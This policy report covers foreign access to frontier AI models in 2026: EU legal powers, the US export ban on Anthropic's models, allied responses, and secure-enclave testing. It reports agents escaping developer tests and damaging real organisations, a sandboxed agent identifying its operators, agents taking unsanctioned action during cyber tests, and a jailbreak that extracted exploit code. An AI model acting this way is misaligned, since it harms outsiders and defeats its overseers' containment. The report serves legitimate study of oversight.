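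These may be the same requests that the AI Office sent in August. Virkkunen listed the same three topics in an October speech, without naming either company. By then, the first topic included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The reports describe questions to the companies, not an evaluation under Article 92.

### Do the rules cover a developer's own tests?

Lawyers were already asking in April 2025 whether the Act applied to models still in development (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Applicability of EU's AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions*). The summer's incidents made the question urgent because both happened during the developers' own tests.

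The lawyers cited by Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, argue that the research exemption excludes such testing from the Act. The wording supports them if the model was not yet on the market. The exemption is also sensible, because developers need to try dangerous things in a laboratory without a regulator treating each failure as an offence.

On 9 October, however, the Commission's Virkkunen called the existing rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Regnier had warned in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". But a recall would achieve little if the model had never left the developer.

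One argument for the Commission's position is that the exemption for testing does not extend to tests "in real world conditions", and the agents damaged real organisations. But the Act defines such tests as deliberate trials of a system for its intended purpose. An agent's escape from a laboratory test is an accident, and the developer did not plan a trial on Hugging Face.

A second argument is that the exemption for work "prior to" release no longer applies once a company has released the model in the EU, even if the accident happened in a laboratory. The legal answer could therefore differ between the two incidents, depending on which model each involved.

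The Commission can also avoid the dispute by asking about the company's other models. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell advanced models in Europe and have to manage the risks from them. If a company couldn't contain an agent during a test, the Commission has good reason to ask how it secures the models it sells. Article 91 covers any information needed to check compliance, so the requests could be lawful even if the incidents fall outside the Act. The Commission would find it much easier to defend a fine for refusing to answer security questions than a fine for the break-ins.

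### If Washington forbids what Brussels demands

An American developer would face conflicting legal demands if the AI Office ordered it to let the Office's evaluators examine a model's weights and US law forbade sharing them with foreigners. This is realistic, since the US government used an export directive in 2026 to restrict foreign access to American models, as the next section explains.

A total ban on foreign access might not cause much conflict. If the developer could not offer the model to Europeans, it would not place it on the EU market, and the AI Office would have no clear right to test it. The case would be harder if Washington let the company sell the model in Europe but forbade it to show foreigners the weights or a version without safeguards. European customers would then be using a model that their regulator could not fully examine.

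The legal argument for Brussels starts with the company's choice to sell in the EU. Article 101 has no exception for companies whose home government forbids them to cooperate. If it had one, any government could free its companies from European supervision by passing a law. The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but a commercial model doesn't qualify just because the NSA also uses it.

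American courts have taken a similar position towards foreign companies. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a French law against handing over evidence did not stop American courts from ordering French companies to produce it. This would make it awkward for the US government to argue that the EU must always give way to an American ban.

The developer's best argument is that it has no real choice. Deliberately violating US export controls can lead to up to 20 years in prison, whereas the company risks a fine under the AI Act. EU fines must be proportionate, so a company that applied for a US licence and was refused would have a strong case for a small fine or none.

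An older European case suggests that much would depend on the form of the American ban. In the *Wood Pulp* judgment (1988), the Court of Justice rejected a defence by American exporters accused of fixing prices, partly because US law allowed their conduct but did not require it. On that reasoning, a request from the White House would not excuse a developer, but a binding order might. The AI Act is too new for a court to have settled the question.

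The two governments would also disagree about security. Washington could argue that every additional person with access to the weights gives foreign spies another opportunity, and that the Commission's power to switch off access logs would make a leak harder to trace. The EU could reply that Article 78 binds its evaluators to secrecy, and that Europeans should not have to rely on a foreign government's assurance about a product sold to them. Both arguments are reasonable, and together they favour supervised access at the developer's premises over a copy of the weights in Brussels.

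Even that would need American permission, because under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. The developer could apply for a licence, and ask the Commission for more time or suggest a less sensitive form of access. The Commission can extend a deadline if the developer gives good reasons, and Article 92 provides for talks before any request for access.

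If the talks failed, the developer could withdraw the model from the EU. The Commission could still fine the developer for an earlier refusal, because it has five years to do so. The Commission could also order the developer to withdraw the model. Either way, European customers would lose the model and the AI Office would still not have examined its weights.

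## Why did Washington restrict foreign access in 2026, and how did its allies respond?

The US government restricted its allies' access to new American models twice in 2026. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models for eighteen days. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. It reportedly dropped that request in October. Officials gave security reasons both times, but none of the reported reasons involved a leak from AISI.

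### From deregulation to reviews

In 2025 the Trump administration worried more about foreign regulators than about foreign testers. That June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. He told it to test models for national security risks and to guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. The instruction about regulation fits the EU's AI Office better than Britain's AISI, which cannot regulate anyone. But British tests can lead to demands for regulation, as the complaint in the House of Lords about Fable 5 showed.

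The administration had also cut back oversight at home. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that President Trump dropped his predecessor's AI policy on his fourth day back in office. That policy had included a plan for the Commerce Department to collect the results of developers' attacks on their own models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the testing agreements of May 2026 as a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach, and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had updated their older agreements.

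### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Much of the text published by the White House concerns the defence of American computer systems. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian networks and to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The part on new models describes a review in several steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, i.e. a secret set of tests that measures a model's cyber abilities, and set a threshold.
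2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building crosses that threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before sharing it with the "trusted partners" that the two have chosen together.

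Some press reports, including the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), described a review of up to a month before public release. The order itself places those 30 days before release to trusted partners, who may get the model well before the public does. If AISI counts as a trusted partner, it has to wait for the American review to finish. The order doesn't define "trusted partner" or mention foreign governments. It presents early access as a way to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, a purpose that fits a bank or a power company better than a foreign testing institute.

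The review is voluntary, and the order states that its section on new models does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval. But that limit applies only to that section. Officials kept their existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The unpublished framework

Officials had 60 days to turn the order into a working framework. On 4 August they reviewed a draft in Washington with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from anonymous sources.

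GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* reports that, according to three people familiar with the meeting, the government would review only "closed" models, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, which developers keep under their own control. The choice is odd on security grounds because a developer can withdraw a closed model after release but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

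Two anonymous sources told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of early partners, but the White House insisted that participation was voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Both accounts could be right if companies are free to stay out of the scheme but need approval for their partners once they join.

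Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology. Because the rules are secret, AISI also cannot tell whether a delay to a developer's test follows a general rule or reflects a decision about Britain.

### The June ban

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small group of trusted partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. The US government and AISI had tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

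At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order's existence and main terms are well established. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the order, and Bloomberg later published the letter. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account.

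Anthropic shut the models off for everyone, Americans included, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Checking their location would not have been enough, since the ban also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a Canadian on a work visa. Other companies had also built the models into their software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a foreign employee could reach a banned model through such software without logging in to Anthropic.

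#### The legal basis

US law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone exports certain goods, software or technology. Normally the department publishes a list of what it controls. In this case its export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular transactions and takes effect immediately. Lutnick relied on two provisions:

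- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security;
- a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second provision is a poor fit for a ban that also covered Britain and Canada. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepted that the models' hacking abilities gave BIS a factual reason to worry about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

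The ban applied to foreign nationals inside the United States because of the deemed export rule. The rule treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, so Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too. Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

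#### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way past Fable's safeguards, and that the company had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Sacks thought the jailbreak gave users a working "cyber weapon". An unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

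Anthropic first responded that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company had seen the technique find a few minor flaws that were already known, and said other public models could find them too.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reported that Amazon researchers had used the technique to get Fable to identify several flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The company's first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

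Both sides agree that somebody got past a safeguard, but they disagree about how much it mattered. Anthropic has the better evidence, because it named the models it compared, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the ban. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the department's own experts seem to have rated the safeguards higher than its order implied.

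Anthropic's poor relations with the administration may have made things worse. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the ban in public. But officials also asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was a request rather than a legal order like the one Anthropic received, but the result was similar. OpenAI released the model on 26 June to a short list of partners that the government had approved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's "preferred long term model".

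#### How access came back

Access returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described them as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so a British engineer at one of the partners could use Mythos 5 before the British government could. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, in which he credited Anthropic with "significant progress".

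On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Mythos 5 took longer to reach partners abroad, including the EU's cybersecurity agency.

In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. It made several promises to the US government:

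- expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- its reports on threats, before publication;
- staff and computing power for joint testing and research.

Some of what Anthropic promised Washington continued earlier work, and none of it prevents the company from working with AISI, but Anthropic made no matching promises to Britain. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Under an export ban, the government had obtained much of what the executive order only invited developers to offer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had concluded in June that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier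 model. That overstates the law, but after the ban any developer would take an informal request more seriously.

### Is a test by a foreign official an export?

If an AISI tester in London sends prompts to an unreleased model on a server in California, the developer has probably exported nothing under the Commerce Department's older view. Mayer Brown cites three opinions from the department's export-control bureau, BIS, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of software as outside export controls if the user received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the controls to remote use. BIS probably lacks that power now, since Congress would otherwise have little need for the bill.

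Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar conclusion based on the regulations. A release is an export of this kind only if it reveals the underlying technology, and someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer never sees the model's weights, design or code. BIS stated in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't enough.

The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay argues that programmers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes finished programs. In any case, AISI has little reason to distil a model it has agreed to test.

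Rozenshtein raises a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of these items are tools for cyberattacks. A model's answer that explains how to build such a tool might therefore be an export. This argument applies more strongly to AISI than to ordinary customers, because AISI's testers ask for dangerous material and often use versions of the model without safeguards. But it would justify controls on particular answers rather than on all use of a model.

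The answer also depends on what the developer shares. The table applies these arguments to the main kinds of access.

| What the developer gives AISI | Under the older approach | Under the letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a model on the developer's servers | Probably not an export, unless an answer contains controlled technology | Licence required |
| Documents about the safeguards | Possibly an export, depending on the technical detail | Unclear, because the letter covered the models themselves |
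| A copy of the weights | Probably an export, although the Trump administration had abandoned a planned general control on weights | Licence required |

The deemed export rule could still apply if AISI's staff examined the weights in California. A licence that covers British citizens would not necessarily cover a colleague from another country.

On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to overturn the ban, arguing in part that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later, but whether it could lawfully impose them again remains unsettled.

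#### Is there an exception for allies?

American export rules favour allies. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, one group of countries, generally close allies and partners, can receive some controlled items without an individual licence. Britain belongs to that group. The separate rules on arms exports also contain an exemption for Britain and Australia, which the law firm Perkins Coie says covers most of their defence trade with the United States. That exemption excludes particularly sensitive technologies.

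Neither arrangement helped Britain in June. Lutnick demanded an "individually validated" licence, which the department grants for a specific transaction, and he made no exception for friendly governments. A future order could easily include such an exception. The letter of 26 June exempted named organisations and their foreign employees, and the department could add AISI to a similar list.

### How the allies responded

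The government of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, spent the weekend after the ban privately asking the White House to restore British access. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* repeats a Telegraph report in which a source close to Trump put the chance of an exemption at zero. Only that unnamed source described the refusal, but the account fits Washington's later decision to lift the controls for everyone. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, responded that AI capability was now the central question for Britain's national security and defence. The government already had a £500 million fund for British developers, and the ban gave ministers a new argument for it.

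At the G7 summit in mid-June, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" when critical systems depend on one supplier. A second supplier would protect Canadian users if one company's model failed, but it would help much less if both suppliers were American and Washington restricted them.

European leaders had another reason to complain. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos only days before the ban, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). At the summit, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that sharing models was in the "mutual interest" of both sides, The National (2026) reported. The leaders also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models, according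 to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

Just Security pointed out that on 5 June Trump had ordered American security agencies to make sure no company could disable an AI system they depended on, yet a week later his government made Anthropic cut off allies who were using Mythos to find flaws in their critical systems.

#### The Five Country Ministerial

The home affairs, interior and security ministers of the Five Eyes countries meet yearly at the Five Country Ministerial. The United States took part in the 2026 meeting, held in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. In the official communiqué, published in the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), the ministers committed to deeper collaboration with industry, including "enabling timely access to frontier models". They also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra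 government scrutiny.

This is the nearest thing to a Five Eyes position on access, and it is vague. The ministers did not specify who should get access or whether it should come before release, and a government can call access "timely" even if it comes after an American review. They described its purpose as supporting secure innovation and strengthening cyber security, which is close to the wording on trusted partners in Trump's order, so they may have meant early access for defenders rather than testing by bodies like AISI. They did not mention sharing test results between intelligence services.

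### The September request

Within two weeks of the Sydney meeting, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, as Ruberry (2026) reported on 9 September in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Anthropic had announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to include partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that AISI did not have access.

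On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Neither company would comment, and the White House did not reply.

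An unnamed senior administration official explained the request to Politico, saying that the White House wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners. The official added that the developers were American companies and that the White House had applied the same policy to every new frontier model.

The claim of a standing policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of both Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before release. American officials may have examined those models first, which would be consistent with the policy, but it had not previously stopped Britain from running its own tests.

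It's also unclear whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Some later reports say it did, including *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a summary of British and American coverage in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. But that article dates the request to late September, more than two weeks after news of the withholding. The White House may have made the request earlier than reported, or Anthropic may have acted on its own understanding of what officials wanted after the June ban.

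#### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and would again let American developers give AISI early access. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the decision covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by Narayan. Reuters repeated the story without independent confirmation. When The Straits Times published the Reuters report as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), representatives of Trump and two companies had not yet responded to questions.

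Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* on 17 November that access had returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption was longer for Anthropic's models, because AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1 by 9 September.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri do not name any model that AISI has tested since the reversal. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in November, and it is not yet clear whether AISI tested them before release. The reversal allowed the companies to share models but did not oblige them to.

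The evidence for the year's main events varies a good deal.

| Event | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| June ban | Anthropic's announcement and the published letter | An official's claim that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release |
| Britain's request for an exemption | Narayan's public comments on the ban | The lobbying and the refusal |
| Withholding of Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's limit to American organisations, and de Zoete's acknowledgement | The claim that Anthropic was following a White House request |
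| September request | No named official | An American official's account and a British official's confirmation |
| October reversal | No comment from the White House or the companies in the first reports | The Telegraph's account of the decision |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can't take early access for granted. They recommend that it focus more on work that doesn't depend on developers' goodwill, such as Inspect, its free testing software, which US evaluators also use. This would keep AISI useful during another interruption, but AISI still couldn't warn ministers about a model it hadn't seen.

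### Which motives does the evidence support?

The best-supported motive is that Washington wanted to protect American systems first. An official gave this as the reason for the September request, and much of Trump's order has the same aim. The restricted releases of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 also went to American organisations first. Early access gives them extra time, which is valuable when a model can find flaws faster than engineers can fix them.

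But this is a better reason to delay a wide release than to delay AISI's testing. Giving a model to a small team of testers does not give it to criminals. British banks and hospitals also use much of the same software as American ones, so delaying Britain's access leaves an ally less prepared. Officials might fear that AISI would publish its findings too early, but they could ask it to delay publication rather than testing.

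There is less evidence that Washington wanted to keep secrets from its allies. Chatham House reports that Anthropic's engineers have helped the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries. An agency that uses a model in such operations has some reason to keep other governments from learning exactly what the model can do. But no official is reported to have given this reason for excluding AISI, and the NSA already shares far more sensitive material with GCHQ.

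Excluding AISI would not do much to prevent theft either. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the institute, told the Guardian that the AI companies' own security could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If Irving is right, a state could steal the models from the companies without going through AISI.

Bargaining power clearly mattered in the government's dealings with Anthropic. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments. CEPA, an American think tank, says voluntary frameworks may need "tools with real coercive weight" behind them, and the June ban was one such tool. The evidence that Washington bargained with its allies is much weaker. Britain and the EU had to ask for access, which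 gave Washington an advantage, but the reports do not mention any demands it made in return.

Dislike of foreign regulation is part of the background, but stopping British regulation was probably not Washington's main aim. CAISI's remit reflects that dislike, as does a remark by Trump, quoted by Kommersant, that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. At the United Nations in September, the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to use his country's G20 presidency to pursue common safety standards, and officials in Washington may have connected AISI with that campaign. But the White House asked only that Britain wait its turn. The White House then gave way the day before Narayan was due to call for stronger security at AI companies, which would have been a strange time to concede if it mainly wanted to prevent British regulation.

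A published timetable would make the White House's motive easier to judge. If it wants only to secure American systems first, it can tell AISI how long a review will take and let testing start when the review ends. An open-ended wait, or one that depended on British policy, would suggest a different motive.

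## Can a foreign evaluator test a model without learning its secrets?

A foreign evaluator can measure what a model does without seeing its weights or the code that runs it. In 2026 Singapore's AI safety institute tested a Google model this way, and also kept its questions hidden from Google. But the evaluator always learns something about the model's abilities, which may be the most sensitive information about it.

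### Secrets on both sides

Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret, just as developers need to protect their models. Questions that a developer sees may end up in the training data of a later model, even by accident, and spoil the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of about half of 31 models.

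Governments also have reason to keep their tests secret. UK AISI says state evaluators can build national security information into tests, and the questions themselves can then reveal secrets. The classified American benchmark for cyber abilities raises the same problem. Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to share the resulting assessments with developers "as appropriate".

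*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing works only if both sides have privacy, and that current methods are especially poor at protecting the evaluator's privacy.

Suppose AISI has 200 classified questions about attacks on electricity networks and wants to put them to an American developer's unreleased model. Some describe unfixed weaknesses in British equipment. The marking scheme is even more sensitive, because it contains the answers. AISI could run this test in five ways.

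### Queries to the developer's servers

In the simplest arrangement, AISI sends each question to the developer's servers over an encrypted connection and marks the model's answers on its own computers. The weights never leave the developer, and 200 answers are far too few to train a copy of the model.

The encryption keeps out eavesdroppers but not the developer, whose servers have to decrypt each question to answer it. The developer can promise not to keep logs, but AISI has no way to check. A government would be very reluctant to send classified questions to a company this way, so AISI would probably have to write unclassified versions, which might not test the same knowledge.

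AISI also can't verify which model is answering. The developer could connect AISI to a more cautious version than the one it plans to sell. Trask, Messing and colleagues mention a related problem with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking where one leading lab tested 27 private versions of its model and published the best score.

Testing an AI agent can reveal more to the developer than the test questions, because everything the agent reads while it works goes to the model, and therefore to the developer's servers. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes how staff put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer system. Despite precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. If an agent did this while running on a developer's model, the developer could read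 it all in the logs.

### The developer's secure room

AISI's testers could instead travel to the developer's office and work on a computer the developer controls. They could examine the model's internal calculations as well as its answers, but the computer could prevent them from copying files. The developer could record each session and check the testers' notes before they left.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, recommend several controls of this kind. Their paper, published by RUSI with support from Google, draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. To prevent theft of a model, they suggest:

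- systems that block the export of data;
- secure enclaves for access to weights;
- security screening of testers;
- limits on what each tester can reach, with logs of every session;
- contracts that require testers to destroy data afterwards.

The paper also rates the risks of each kind of access. Ordinary queries carry a high risk that someone will get around the safeguards, but only a medium risk of model theft. Permission to read the model's internals raises the risk of theft to high. Permission to change them is the most dangerous overall, because a tester could remove safeguards or plant a hidden fault. The paper describes these ratings as indicative and reports no trials of the controls.

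The paper covers private evaluation companies and independent researchers and expressly excludes government regulators and law enforcement, so a developer can't simply apply its recommendations to AISI or the AI Office. Contracts and screening work reasonably well with a small company that wants to be hired again, but less well with a state, which can change the law and may not let a foreign company screen its officials.

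A secure room protects the developer much better than it protects AISI. The testers have to type the 200 questions into the developer's computer, where the developer can read them. Employees with security clearances could supervise the session, but the British government would have to trust them with its secrets. The developer would still face some risk, because the testers would remember some of what they saw. The testers might also need an American licence to see it under the deemed export rule.

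### A copy on the government's network

If the developer delivers a copy of the model to a British government network with no internet connection, AISI can use the classified questions in their original form. AISI staff run the test and mark the answers, and the developer learns only what AISI decides to report.

The US government has done something similar with an American model. From April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, tested whether Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The NNSA later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, and the public accounts don't show whether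 NNSA staff could have copied the weights.

In the British case, the weights would leave the United States, so the developer would probably need an export licence. Isolating the network keeps out hackers on the internet, but it does not stop the network's administrators from copying the model. The developer would also have to rely on AISI to delete the model after testing. AISI would need enough specialised chips to run it, and staff who could make it work without the developer's usual systems.

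An isolated network also limits what AISI can measure. In one exercise, UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks. It gave the models internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. The 200 written questions don't need the internet, but many tests of agents do.

Internet access also creates risks. During one of AISI's cyber tests, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October 2026 AISI described the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained. A developer deciding whether to hand over its weights would want to know how much of that work had been done.

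### A secure enclave

A secure enclave is hardware that runs code on data that neither side can read. The technology already protects companies that rent computers from a cloud provider they don't fully trust. For a test, the developer and AISI both have to be sure that the enclave will run only the software they agreed on, and that nobody can look inside. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe how this works:

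1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip makes a digital signature. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The owner of the computer sees only scrambled data.
3. As each layer of software loads, the system calculates a "hash", a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report of these codes.
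4. The developer and AISI each compare the report with the codes for software they have inspected. They also check that the report contains a random number they have just supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
5. If everything matches, they send their material to the enclave in encrypted form.

In the example, the developer would send the weights and the code that runs the model, while AISI would send the 200 questions and the marking scheme. The enclave would run the test only after both sides had approved the code, and would send the result to the agreed recipients. It would then shut down and delete everything. One side has to launch the enclave and pay for it, but this gives that side no extra power except to switch it off.

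The code itself may contain trade secrets. PySyft, free software from a non-profit called OpenMined, lets each side hide parts of its code. The enclave then checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

#### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined first tried this with staff from AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that neither side used real secrets. The test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of AISI's questions.

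The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds of that. People spent the rest preparing and approving the work, which would take much longer for a larger test. The pilot also left the model's architecture visible, which a developer would not accept for an unreleased model.

#### The 2026 trials

In August 2026 Google announced trials that used real secrets. Its model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Gemini model whose weights are not public. AVERI, an American research institute that works on AI auditing, tested it with unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with private prompts meant to draw out content that would be harmful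 in Singapore.

The trials ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor that encrypted the rest of the memory. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or responses. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them themselves.

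The Singapore trial is the best evidence that a foreign government can test an American company's model while both sides keep their secrets. But the model was already on sale, and the prompts were private rather than classified. Google and its partners reported that the method worked but did not report the model's scores.

Trask, Messing and colleagues, who include Google staff, acknowledge several weaknesses:

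- some of Google's code was proprietary, and rewriting it would have taken too much work, so AVERI had to accept code it could not fully check;
- outsiders could not rebuild every part of the system software themselves to confirm that it matched the published code;
- Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

An enclave is supposed to protect users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together against them. In these trials, Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model, so the evaluators partly relied on Google not to look at their questions. AISI could ask to use another company's cloud, as in 2024, when the enclave ran on Microsoft's. The enclave would still depend on American chips, and British officials would have to decide whether to trust those chips with classified questions. Researchers have also found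 ways to extract data from earlier enclaves.

#### Size and cost

The largest models don't fit on one chip. The H100 in the trials had 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes and needs at least 13 such chips. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between those chips could leak information about the model. Google and its partners list larger clusters as their next step.

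Running a model in an enclave adds less than 5% to the computing work. Legal agreements and code review take far more effort. The method's developers have not published a price per test, but Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists a two-year grant of $10,943,400 from Open Philanthropy, an American funder. That money pays for development, so later tests should cost much less.

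Governments are interested in this kind of testing. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to work with OpenMined on tests in which the data, model or questions must stay confidential, including for national security reasons (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), Isaac, Messing and Lum of Google suggest that government bodies could use the method for highly sensitive tests.

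#### A test the developer can't see

Hiding the questions creates a new problem for a developer that worries about spies. If AISI can send any question and read every answer, someone could use the "test" to plan a real attack on another country's electricity network. The developer might notice this if the test ran on its own servers, but could not if it ran in an enclave.

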